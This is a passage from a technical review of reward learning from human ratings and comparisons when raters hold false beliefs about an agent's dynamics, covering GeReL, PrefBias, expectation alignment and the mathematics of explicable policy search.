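Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that every explanation (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite but always plans as if she wanted the opposite of that. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second takes hardly any more information to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal supporting arguments, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than some absurd ones, but the argument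 about reversed rewards does not depend on this. They conclude that inferring a person's reward requires assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that observation cannot supply them.

Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies only when the reasoning process itself is unknown. They write C(R, M) = Γ, where C is the process by which a person turns the reward R and her belief M about the dynamics into ratings Γ. If C is unknown, one can pick any reward and find a process that produces the observed ratings from it. GeReL fixes C in advance by assuming that people work out a noisily rational policy and rate runs by the geometric mean. The reward and the belief must then produce the ratings through that process.

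They are right about the theorem, but fixing C helps less than it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the human failings that a planner has to include, so GeReL specifies only part of the planner and leaves the person's beliefs open. Suppose a person gives high ratings whenever the robot uses its umbrella in the rain. She may dislike wet robots and believe that umbrellas keep them dry, or she may like wet robots and believe that umbrellas soak them. Her reasoning and her ratings are the same in both cases.

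If beliefs can be completely arbitrary, this trick works for any reward that is not the same in every state. A perfectly rational person with such a reward would expect any given policy if she believed that its actions always led to the best state and all other actions led to the worst. She can be excluded only by assuming that nobody has beliefs like hers.

Gong and Zhang concede that the ratings still do not determine a unique solution, and that having to learn the belief as well makes this worse. The only remedies they know of are built-in assumptions, and they count GeReL's use of a normal distribution as one. But the normal distribution is mostly a mathematical convenience and contains no information about umbrellas. GeReL also treats the reward and the belief as independent in its distribution q, so it cannot represent the conclusion that the rater either dislikes wet robots and trusts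 umbrellas or likes wet robots and thinks umbrellas soak them. It will tend to converge on one of these explanations without indicating that the other fits just as well.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, face the same problem when learning from demonstrations. An expert may choose an action because she values its result highly or because she overestimates her chance of getting it. Their prior favours beliefs close to the observed dynamics, which they say somewhat reduces the ambiguity. Such a prior would rule out the belief that umbrellas soak robots. But the stronger it is, the closer the method comes to assuming that the rater's belief is correct, which is the assumption that produced the reversed rewards on the grid.

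More data of the right kind can also help. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) have a program learn how a person plans from tasks where her reward is already known, then use this to infer her reward in other tasks. Learning how she plans could work better than assuming it wrongly, but the neural network this required introduced errors that outweighed the benefit. Reddy and colleagues (2018) also take the reward as known and infer only the person's belief. An easier option is to ask people what they believe, as Gong and Zhang did in the coffee study. They used the answers only to check GeReL's results, but a designer could build them into the prior, including that of PrefBias, Gong's later method for learning from comparisons.

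How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the robot uses the estimate. Gong and Zhang suggest that it could tell the person about her mistake or, where feasible, behave as she expects. The robot must determine whether she is wrong about umbrellas or dislikes wet robots before it can correct her. It doesn't need to settle this to behave explicably in the rain, because she expects it to use the umbrella in either case.

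## Learning from comparisons made under false beliefs

Like GeReL, PrefBias, the later method in Gong's dissertation, aims to find out what a person wants when she has a false belief about the domain dynamics. It learns from comparisons instead of ratings, and it works in continuous tasks, where the agent can be at any position and move at any speed. Its aim is the reverse of explicability, in which the agent adapts to the person's belief. PrefBias estimates that belief only to remove its effect on the learned reward. The agent then uses that reward and the true dynamics to choose its actions.

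Gong's example is a robot that delivers packages on a campus and has to cross a street. The best way is the pedestrian crossing, because the robot is good at avoiding people. A user who thinks it is bad at this prefers that it take a footbridge, which is farther away and uses more energy. If a program fits an ordinary reward to her comparisons, the reward will favour the bridge, and the robot will take it every time.

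### Adding the belief to the comparison formula

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, each segment has a weight equal to the exponential of its summed reward, R. PrefBias multiplies this by the probability that the rater would have given to what happened in the segment:

weight = T_H(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · T_H(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · exp(R),

P(rater chooses segment 1) = weight₁ / (weight₁ + weight₂).

T_H stands for what the rater believes the dynamics to be. The full formula also includes the probability of the starting state, which makes no difference when both segments start in the same state.

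Suppose segment A shows the robot at the crossing and segment B shows it on the bridge, each in two steps. The user's own reward is 4 for A and 3 for B, because A saves energy. But she thinks each step at the crossing had only a 50% chance of going as smoothly as shown, which gives A a believed probability of 0.25. For B she thinks the chance was 90% per step, which gives 0.81. The weights are 0.25 × e⁴ ≈ 13.65 and 0.81 × e³ ≈ 16.27, so she chooses A with probability 0.46. The ordinary formula leaves out her beliefs and predicts 0.73. If a program used that formula to fit a reward to her answers, it would place the crossing about 0.2 points below the bridge instead of 1 point above it.

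This formula needs much less computation than GeReL's because PrefBias uses only the believed probabilities of the steps in the two clips, not the rater's whole expected policy.

PrefBias relies on a questionable assumption about raters. Its formula counts an unlikely event against a clip, even when the event is welcome. In the lottery ticket example, suppose the rater thinks one ticket in a thousand wins and values a win 5 points above a loss. The formula predicts that she will pick the winning clip only 13% of the time. That might be a reasonable prediction if she were judging a mixture of "better" and "more expected", but it is a strange one if she was only asked which clip she prefers. If real raters ignore how likely a clip was, PrefBias will correct for a bias that is not in their answers. In the delivery robot example, a user who judged the two clips by reward alone would choose the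 crossing 73% of the time. Given her true belief, PrefBias would then put the crossing 2.2 points above the bridge instead of 1.

### Two networks and a starting point

PrefBias represents the unknowns with two neural networks. The reward network takes a state and an action and returns one number. The belief network takes the same input and returns a normal distribution for the next state, with a mean and a spread. Both are Bayesian neural networks, in which every internal parameter has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so the program can keep track of how uncertain it still is. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

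KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ)) − E[log P(answers | w, φ)].

Here w and φ are the parameters of the reward network and the belief network, p is the prior and q is the current estimate. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first two terms penalise estimates that differ from the prior, and the last term favours estimates that make the rater's actual answers probable. The program updates the two networks in turn.

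The logarithm of a segment's weight is the sum of the rewards and the logarithms of the believed probabilities, which makes it difficult to separate a rater's wants from their beliefs. For a step close to the edge of a pit, a rater who dislikes the place (reward −1) but is certain that the agent will get past it gives the same score as a rater who has nothing against the place (reward 0) but thinks the agent has only a 37% chance of getting past. Clips in which the agent falls would help to tell the two raters apart, because the believed probabilities of passing and falling must add up to one. But if the agent is actually safe near the pit, it never produces such clips.

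The prior therefore has a lot of influence. Gong assumes that a person's belief is a distorted version of the truth. The program trains a third network on the agent's own experience to predict the next state, then centres the belief network's prior on the third network's parameters. There is no such knowledge for the reward, so its prior starts from random values.

Gong also proposes a rule for choosing which clips to show. For each candidate pair, the program predicts the rater's choice twice, once with the estimated true dynamics and once with the estimated belief, and picks the pairs whose predictions differ most. If the true chance of a smooth passage is the same at the crossing and on the bridge, the predictions for the delivery robot are 73% and 46%, so that pair is worth showing. A pair with both predictions at 73% would reveal little about the false belief.

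### Five simulated tasks

Gong tested PrefBias with synthetic raters, programs that answered according to the true reward and an invented false belief. Gong compared it with PEBBLE, an established method that learns from comparisons and assumes the rater's belief is correct. The upper benchmark, or oracle, was soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained directly on the true reward.

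| Task | True dynamics | Synthetic rater's belief | Result for PrefBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with two corridors | The agent moves well on ice but may get stuck in sand | The agent slips on ice and copes with sand | Matches the oracle |
| Navigation around a pit | The agent can pass close to the pit | The agent may fall in when it comes close | Matches the oracle |
| Lunar Lander, landing a spacecraft | An invisible wind pushes the craft to the right | There is no wind | Falls short of the oracle, as does PEBBLE |
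| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Some movements contain random noise | The robot moves reliably | Much better than PEBBLE, but varies widely between runs |
| Cheetah, a running robot | Some movements contain random noise | The robot moves reliably | Closer to the oracle than PEBBLE |

In the two navigation tasks, PrefBias needed 800 comparisons to match the oracle. Because it had two models to fit, it also needed more practice in the environment than PEBBLE before its behaviour settled. PEBBLE failed as expected, with its agent taking the sandy corridor in the first task and a detour around the pit in the second, where the PrefBias agent took the short way past the pit. In the first task, PEBBLE's agent initially found a nearly optimal route while exploring and reached the oracle's level, but the learned reward then steered it away from the ice. On Hopper, PEBBLE's return stayed close to zero.

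On a navigation task, the version with a prior based on the true dynamics recovered the rater's belief, while a version that started from random parameters did worse on the belief, the reward and the resulting behaviour. Random parameters are a weak baseline, since they amount to an arbitrary belief about how the agent moves. The query rule performed only slightly differently from three simpler ones, such as picking pairs at random. Gong suspects that it favours clips that reveal the rater's belief over clips that reveal her reward.

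These are good results for tasks in which PEBBLE goes badly wrong, but the tests suited the method. The synthetic raters weighed reward and belief together, as PrefBias assumes people do, and most of their beliefs were wrong about one feature of an otherwise familiar world, as the prior assumes. No rater believed that the controls were reversed, as in the hardest tests of GeReL. No people supplied comparisons, so it is still unknown whether people mark down clips they consider improbable.

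### Raters who look ahead

In PrefBias, a false belief affects only how likely the rater finds the events in the clip. But she may also think about what will happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. One clip shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. Most people would choose the two steps, although their total reward is lower. But someone who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right would choose the single step.

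Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a segment by its summed reward plus V, the future reward the rater expects from the segment's last state onwards. They call this sum the bootstrapped return. A program learns the reward and V together from the comparisons, and the agent uses only the reward. V can be completely wrong, for example because the rater misunderstands the grid or doubts the agent's skill. Dandekar and colleagues also expect beliefs about the agent's skill to influence choices.

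The central theorem assumes that some reward function can express what the person wants in the long run, and that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. Under these assumptions, if a reward and V together reproduce all her preferences between segments, that reward expresses her real goals, even if the future she imagines is impossible.

To test the idea, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and stay there. One believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the other side. The program recovered the same reward from both raters, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. A designer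 could pair clips this way without modelling anyone's beliefs, although this removes only the effect of beliefs about what happens after the clip.

The method depends on people choosing by bootstrapped return. If they have false beliefs and choose by regret, which compares each action with the best one available, neither this method nor the two common alternatives can be relied on to recover the right reward. Marklund and Van Roy include this case in their comparison of the methods. It is worrying because other researchers had proposed that regret matches the way people choose more closely than summed reward does.

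A wrong model of the rater can distort the reward even when all her beliefs are true. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that the ordinary formula can miss this distinction completely. If raters compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, and the comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward equals V plus a constant, so states that only lead to reward are treated as rewarding in themselves.

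Marklund and colleagues illustrate the damage with an agent that moves through three states. It waits in the first, loses 1 point in the middle state, and reaches a goal worth many points before starting again. If the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 15 steps on average, a circuit earns 19 points in 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. But the value of the middle state is almost 17 points above that of the first, because the goal comes next. An agent trained on value as if it were reward can collect those points at every step by never leaving the middle state. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result in this task. They also prove that mixing even a little value into the reward is enough to cause this when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The proof covers only this small example, but they expect similar failures wherever an agent can linger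 in a state that is useful only for reaching another.

More data would not help here, because the theorem about value already assumes unlimited comparisons. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) find a similar limit when the learning program, rather than the rater, has an inaccurate model of the dynamics. The program cannot observe the true state and has to infer it with this model. Part of the error in the learned reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part caused by the inaccurate model remains until someone improves the model.

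### Expectations behind a written reward

False beliefs also affect rewards that people write by hand. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor whose robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can do nothing afterwards. The supervisor has the switches mixed up, so any reward that she expects to lead to the safe state makes the robot press the wrong switch, and she would think a reward that worked was a mistake. The paper concludes that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both the human's model and the robot's.

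The example works because the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would be correct in both models. But people often reward means as well as ends, and Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that designers write their preferred solution into the reward.

They therefore treat the written reward as a clue to something more basic, the person's expectation set. This is a list of limits on how often the agent should visit certain states, such as "never" for a forbidden state and "more than never" for a goal. The set says nothing about how the agent should get from one place to another. Their algorithm reconstructs it as follows:

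1. It finds every optimal policy for the written reward in the human's model. States that none of these policies visits might be forbidden, and states that all of them visit might be goals.
2. It looks for a policy that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals under the true dynamics.
3. If there is no such policy, it identifies the states that cause the conflict and asks the person whether the robot really has to avoid or visit them. It then returns to the previous step with her answers.

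The robot stays in the states the person expects for as long as it can, and asks permission before leaving them. This is close to explicable behaviour, but adds the explicit request.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with a program answering the questions. In one, the robot could use a movable walkway that the human did not know about. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, with the highest average on a grid of 121 cells, and the slowest problems took less than four minutes. The algorithm guarantees that any policy it accepts violates no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of a true one, violated between about one and six expectations on average. This version of inverse reward design could not ask questions, so the comparison shows the value of asking as much as the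 value of expectation sets.

The algorithm's main weakness is that it needs the human's model in advance, as Kulkarni and colleagues' planner did. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest learning the model with methods such as Gong and Zhang's, but that would bring back the problem of separating what the person believes from what the person wants.

### Evaluators who misread what happened

A rater can also be wrong about what the agent did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to attribute such feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believes she saw, so that her approval counts in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

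They describe behaviour by features and assume that an evaluator adds up the value of each feature, multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present. In one example, a child called Alice scores four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
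| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that non-linear telling is worth 2 to her and moral lessons are worth −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough because the program already has the right list of features and their believed strengths.

Feedback can reveal the value of an event only if the event, or the rater's belief in it, varies enough across what she judges. Suppose a rater scores four pieces of computer code, one of which contains a security hole that she does not notice. She believes that none of the four has a hole, so her scores contain no information about how much she minds holes. A reward that favours security holes fits her feedback as well as one that penalises them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a hole that she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misses the other hole. The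 clips near the pit have a similar lack of variation.

Lang and Forré prove that the model of the evaluator's beliefs need not be exact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models, whose internal features might include the ones people use, but they don't test this experimentally. Their main theory assumes that evaluators can give exact scores, and only an appendix deals with comparisons.

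### Removing a bias or respecting it

Gong intends PrefBias for agents that work unobserved. Such an agent can do what is best under the true dynamics, though Gong concedes that it may look odd to an onlooker. Gong argues that an agent with an observer should respect her belief, because beliefs are hard to change and she may lose trust in an agent that ignores them. By this reasoning, the delivery robot could use the crossing at night and the bridge when the worried user is watching.

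Respecting the rater's beliefs is also technically easier, because the agent does not have to separate what she wants from what she believes. Gong says that learning the two separately is possible but impractical, and explicable policy search avoids it.

The two approaches also fail differently. PrefBias may mistake a real preference for a false belief. For example, the user might prefer the bridge because the robot frightens children at the crossing. If PrefBias attributes her preference to doubts about the robot's skill, the robot will override a wish it should have obeyed. An agent that respects her belief won't make this mistake, but it may act on her mistaken beliefs about danger. In the two-corridor task, the rater expects the agent to take the sand, where it can get stuck.

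Correcting the person would avoid the dilemma only if the robot is right about the crossing and about why she avoids it, and if she believes what it tells her. Mechergui and Sreedharan's questions are less demanding because she only has to decide whether a particular state is acceptable, and she can keep her beliefs about how the robot works.

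## How explicable policy search works

An agent that respects a mistaken observer's beliefs will often do its task less well, so its designer has to decide how much performance to give up. Explicable policy search (EPS) leaves this decision to a single number. Gong and Zhang define the best policy π as the one with the highest value of

expected return + λ · explicability score.

The return is the discounted sum of the engineered rewards in one run. The reconciliation factor, λ, sets the weight on explicability. When λ = 0, the agent ignores the observer's expectations, and as λ grows, it gives up more reward to match them. λ is the same throughout the task, though Gong and Zhang suggest it could vary with the state. A robot could then put more weight on behaving as expected in a crowded corridor than in an empty one.

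### Scoring whole runs

The simplest score would be the average probability of the agent's runs in the human's model. Gong and Zhang reject it because they want each run to happen exactly as often as the human expects. Suppose she expects a delivery robot to take the left corridor on six days out of ten and the right one on four. A robot that always goes left gets an average probability of 0.6, while one that divides its trips exactly as she expects gets only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

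They therefore use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

score = −KL(p_A ‖ p_H) = −E[log p_A(τ) − log p_H(τ)].

Here p_A(τ) is the probability of run τ under the agent's policy and the true dynamics, p_H(τ) is its probability in the human's model, and E is the average over the runs the agent produces. The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and negative otherwise. The robot that divides its trips now gets 0, and the one that always goes left gets log 0.6, or about −0.51.

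It is debatable whether people find a robot surprising for being too regular. The observer can't tell the two robots apart after one trip, but if a month passes without a trip through the right corridor, she might start to wonder why.

Because the average covers the agent's own runs, the score penalises the agent for doing things the observer thinks unlikely, and the penalty has no upper limit. If the agent has any chance of doing something she considers impossible, the score is minus infinity. Noisy rationality gives every action a nonzero probability in her model, but outcomes can still be impossible.

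### From runs to steps

The logarithm of a run's probability is a sum over its steps. The agent's model and the human's model have the same distribution of starting states, which therefore cancels out. That leaves four logarithms for each step:

score = −E Σ [log T(s′ | s, a) + log π(a | s) − log T_H(s′ | s, a) − log π_H(a | s)].

Here, T is the true dynamics and T_H is the dynamics the observer believes in. The agent's policy is π, and the expected policy is π_H. The terms with T compare real outcomes with believed ones, and the terms with π compare the agent's choices with the expected ones.

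If the observer's beliefs are correct, the terms with T also cancel. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) contains this simpler calculation for two policies that act in the same world. The divergence between the policies' runs is then the sum, over all steps, of the average divergence between their choices. A biased belief adds to the divergence even when the agent chooses only expected actions. The agent can reduce this added divergence by avoiding places where the observer is wrong about the dynamics, and Gong and Zhang note that their objective gives it an incentive to do so.

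### Ice or sand

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, an agent earns 10 points for reaching its goal and can get there over ice or sand. It moves well on ice and poorly on sand, but the observer believes the opposite.

| | Ice | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance of success the observer believes in | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Probability with which she expects this choice | 0.20 | 0.80 |
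| Expected return | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Divergence due to the choice | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Divergence due to the outcome | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Explicability score | −2.10 | −0.53 |

If the agent always makes the same choice, the divergence due to the choice is −log 0.2 for ice and −log 0.8 for sand. The divergence due to the outcome compares the true and believed chances. For ice it is 0.95 · log(0.95 / 0.50) + 0.05 · log(0.05 / 0.50), or about 0.49.

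The objective is therefore 9.5 − 2.10λ for ice and 6 − 0.53λ for sand. With λ = 1 the agent takes the ice (7.4 against 5.5), and with λ = 3 it takes the sand (4.4 against 3.2). The agent switches at the λ equal to the gap in return divided by the gap in explicability, which is 3.5 / 1.57, or about 2.23.

This makes λ the number of reward points that the agent will give up for one unit of explicability. If success earned 100 points instead of 10, the agent would switch at λ = 22.3. *IncentRL* (2026) works out a similar decision in which an agent weighs reward against preferred outcomes instead of expected ones. One action earns no reward but matches the preferences exactly, while the other earns 1 and diverges from them by log 4, so the agent switches at a weight of 1 / log 4, about 0.72.

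If the observer is overconfident about how well the agent can move, the explicability score can favor a route she doesn't expect. Suppose she believes that the agent succeeds on sand 99.9% of the time. It actually fails there four times in ten, which she considers almost impossible, so the score for sand drops to −2.31. Ice then has both a higher return and a higher explicability score, so no value of λ would make the agent take the sand, although she still expects it to with probability 0.8. This makes some sense, because an agent that keeps getting stuck where she thought it almost never would may surprise her more than one that takes an unexpected route.

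The result also depends on the assumption that she sees both actions and their results. If she learned only whether the agent arrived, she would expect success with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The scores would then be −0.08 for ice and −0.13 for sand, and the agent would have no reason to leave the ice.

The sharp switch at 2.23 comes from considering only agents that always make the same choice. An agent that sometimes takes the ice and sometimes the sand can get closer to the observer's own mixed expectations. Its best probability of taking the ice is

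1 / (1 + exp(1.57 − 3.5/λ)),

which is 87% with λ = 1, 50% with λ = 2.23 and 40% with λ = 3. As λ becomes very large, the probability approaches 17%, not the 20% that the observer expects, because her belief about ice is further from the truth than her belief about sand.

Gong writes that EPS reduces to standard reinforcement learning when the observer has correct beliefs and the same reward as the designer. Strictly, this is true only if the observer also expects perfect behaviour. A noisily rational observer expects occasional mistakes, so the score gives the agent a slight reason to make some. But in a one-step decision like this one, the agent's most likely choice would still be the best.

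### One function in place of two

The agent has no direct access to T_H or π_H. Gong and Zhang do not estimate them separately, because their objective contains only the sum of log T_H and log π_H. They learn this sum as a single function, the surrogate reward:

u_H(s, a) = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s).

A step has a high u_H if the observer expected the action and thought its outcome likely. The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit u_H to expectation comparisons.

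The other two terms, −log T and −log π, turn into entropies when averaged. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p · log p, measures how unpredictable it is. It is 0 for a certain outcome and log 4, about 1.39, for four equally likely ones. Putting everything together gives the reshaped reward that the agent receives for each step:

r(s, a) + λ · [u_H(s, a) + H_T(s, a) + H_π(s)].

The environment entropy H_T measures how unpredictable the result of an action is, and the policy entropy H_π measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is.

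With exact values, the reshaped reward gives the same scores as before. For ice, u_H is log(0.2 × 0.5) = −2.303 whether the agent succeeds or fails. For sand, it is −0.329 after a success and −2.526 after a failure, which averages to −1.207. The environment entropy is 0.199 for ice and 0.673 for sand, and the policy entropy is zero if the agent always makes the same choice. Adding these terms gives −2.104 for ice and −0.534 for sand.

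Unlike in the original objective, the discount factor applies to u_H and the entropies as well as to the engineered reward. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that this is an approximation. In a long task, it makes late surprises count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a surprise at the hundredth step counts only 37% as much as one at the first.

Gong compares EPS to a kind of transfer learning in which an agent trains in one environment to act in another with different dynamics. In EPS, the other environment exists only in the observer's mind, so the agent cannot collect experience there and must rely on her answers.

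### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores every step.
2. A neural network learns the true dynamics from the stored steps. For each state and action it returns a normal distribution over the next state, with a mean and a spread.
3. The program selects pairs of segments whose comparison it is uncertain about, and the rater says which segment in each pair is more expected.
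4. A second network fits u_H to the answers so far.
5. The program recalculates the rewards of the stored steps with the new u_H.
6. Once enough data has accumulated, soft actor-critic improves the policy using the reshaped reward.

Soft actor-critic, which served as the upper benchmark for PrefBias, jointly trains a critic that estimates how much reward will follow each action and an actor that shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The algorithm also adds a bonus for policy entropy, weighted by a temperature, so it can supply the term H_π. The temperature would have to equal λ to match the objective exactly. Gong and Zhang took most of their settings from an existing implementation of soft actor-critic.

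The recalculation in step 5 is necessary because soft actor-critic reuses old experience. Suppose u_H for a step over ice falls from 0.3 to −0.8 after a round of answers. With λ = 2, the reward stored for that step is now 2.2 points too high, and without recalculation the critic would keep learning from it. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that cope better with a changing reward but need much more experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which Gong later compared with PrefBias, introduced relabelling all past experience after every update so that the agent could keep reusing it.

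A program can measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues also describe choosing pairs for which the predicted answer is closest to 50%. This can waste questions, because a prediction of 50% may be correct for two segments that the rater finds equally expected.

The dynamics network is needed only for the environment entropy, since soft actor-critic can learn without a model of the environment. Gong and Zhang train the network by minimising the squared error of its predictions. But this loss does not by itself train the network to predict the correct spread, and the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its spread. If the network predicts half the true spread of a two-dimensional position in both directions, the entropy is about 1.39 too low.

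The loop also relies on the observer's beliefs staying the same. An observer who repeatedly watches the agent cross the ice safely may stop believing that it slips, and her later answers would then conflict with her earlier ones. Gong and Zhang consider it reasonable to assume fixed beliefs when the error comes from a deep-rooted bias. They concede that this is less reasonable when the observer merely lacks information, in which case the program would have to track her changing beliefs.

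### The missing next state

Gong and Zhang call u_H necessary and sufficient for finding an explicable policy, and state as a proposition that it is unique. However, the network they train differs slightly from the function they define. The believed dynamics, T_H(s′ | s, a), depend on the next state s′, but their appendix gives the network only the current state and action. The network cannot assign −0.329 to sand after a success and −2.526 after a failure, because its input is the same in both cases.

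This need not be a problem, because to choose an action the agent needs only the average value of u_H over what may happen next, which depends on the state and action alone. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that two rewards with the same average over next states give every action the same long-run value, and so lead to the same optimal policies. However, the average is valid only for the dynamics over which it was taken, which matters when reusing u_H in other tasks.

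But fitting the network to comparisons does not generally produce this average. Suppose a rater compares many crossings of ice with many crossings of sand and sees how each one ends. If she answers as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, she chooses sand 88% of the time when the sand crossing succeeds, 44% of the time when it fails, and 70% of the time overall. A network that does not receive the outcomes as input fits this 70% with a gap of 0.87 between sand and ice, while the gap between the true averages is 1.10. With the smaller gap, the agent switches to sand at a λ of 2.60 instead of 2.23.

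In longer segments, the score of the next state can reflect some of the surprise. For example, being stuck in sand could get a low score. But the score would be the same however the agent got stuck, even if one of the ways would not surprise the observer.

### A constant that comparisons cannot fix

The argument for uniqueness starts from the requirement that u_H reproduce the probabilities of all runs in the human's model. This means that for every run

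Σ u_H = Σ (log T_H + log π_H) + C₁,

where C₁ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A run may consist of a single step, so u_H must equal log T_H + log π_H + C₁ at every step. But then a run of five steps contains the constant five times, while the equation allows it only once. Gong and Zhang conclude that C₁ has to be zero.

This argument works only if runs of different lengths share the same C₁. In the procedure that EPS adapts, raters compare segments of equal length, so the constant can't be inferred from their answers, however many are collected.

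Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons can determine the reward of every possible step, but under much more favorable conditions. Their theorem allows segments of any length, including empty ones. An empty segment has a total reward of zero, so comparing it with a single step shows how far that step's reward is from zero. The theorem also requires unlimited data and exactly the right kind of noise in the answers. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length.

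People would probably struggle with the comparisons that this theorem needs, because it is hard to say whether a robot's step is more expected than nothing at all. They could compare clips of different lengths, but the formula favors the shorter clip even when all the steps are equally probable. If every step has a probability of 0.8, a five-step clip has a probability of 0.33 and a nine-step clip has 0.13. The formula then predicts that a rater will call the shorter clip more expected 71% of the time, although nothing unusual happens in either. GeReL avoids this problem by taking a root of the product of the step probabilities.

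The constant matters because routes can have different lengths. Suppose a goal pays 100 points and every step costs 1, as in Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks. A short route past a pit takes five steps and has an explicability score of −3. A detour takes nine steps and has a score of −2. With λ = 2 and no discounting, the totals are

- 95 − 6 = 89 for the short route,
- 91 − 4 = 87 for the detour.

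The agent should take the short route. Adding 0.5 to u_H at every step does not change any comparison of equal-length segments, but it gives the short route 5 more points and the detour 9 more. The totals become 94 and 96, so the agent takes the detour. Someone who saw this result might think the agent was respecting the observer's fear of the pit.

A larger constant could keep the agent from ever finishing. If u_H is too high by 1 at every step, each extra step adds 2 points and subtracts 1, so the agent scores higher by wandering unless the wandering looks unexpected enough to cancel the gain.

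Researchers who train agents to imitate experts know this problem well. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal judge that gives a fixed positive reward whenever the agent does what the expert would do, and zero otherwise. Even then, the agent may loop through the task instead of completing it, because each additional step can earn more reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the bias to the end of the task, after which the agent implicitly receives zero reward. A positive reward per step therefore acts as a bonus for continuing, and a negative one as a penalty for taking longer.

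Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because an episode that ends when a robot falls over already gives the agent information about its task. Equal lengths also made an unknown constant in the learned reward harmless, since it added the same total to every episode. The documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, warns that tests of learned rewards can be deeply misleading when episodes vary in length.

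In principle, EPS could determine the constant without comparing different lengths. The exponential of u_H is the probability that the observer assigns to an action and its outcome together, and at any state these probabilities must add up to one. For ice and sand they are 0.10, 0.10, 0.72 and 0.08. Adding 0.5 to every u_H would raise the total to 1.65, which would reveal the error. But this check needs a network that takes the next state into account, and in a continuous task it would have to cover infinitely many actions and outcomes.

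### What λ means after normalising

Gong and Zhang recognise that finding the unique u_H would require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which is not feasible. They write that they "simply normalize the learned rewards". If normalising means subtracting the average m and dividing by the spread σ, as is usual, the reshaped reward becomes

r + λ · [(u_H − m)/σ + H_T + H_π].

The weight on the observer's expectations is now λ/σ, but the weight on the entropies is still λ, so no choice of λ reproduces the original objective unless σ is 1.

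Subtracting the average also replaces an unknown constant with an arbitrary one. With exact values, the sum of u_H and the two entropies averages zero or less at every state, because it is the negative of a divergence. The agent can therefore avoid a penalty by behaving exactly as expected, but it can never gain reward by continuing. Normalised rewards average zero, so some are positive, and in a task that ends at the goal they may reward the agent for taking longer.

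The scale is uncertain even before normalising. Marklund and Van Roy prove for their own model of choice that preferences between segments fix the reward only up to an added constant and a positive factor. Noisy answers contain more information, because a rater who chooses sand over ice 99% of the time reveals a larger gap than one who does so 70% of the time, as long as the Bradley-Terry formula describes her noise correctly. If her answers are twice as decisive as the formula assumes, all the gaps in u_H come out twice as large. If she never makes a mistake, the fit keeps improving as the gaps grow, and they stop growing only if the designer sets a limit. Gong and Zhang set one by clipping the network's output to a fixed range before normalising it.

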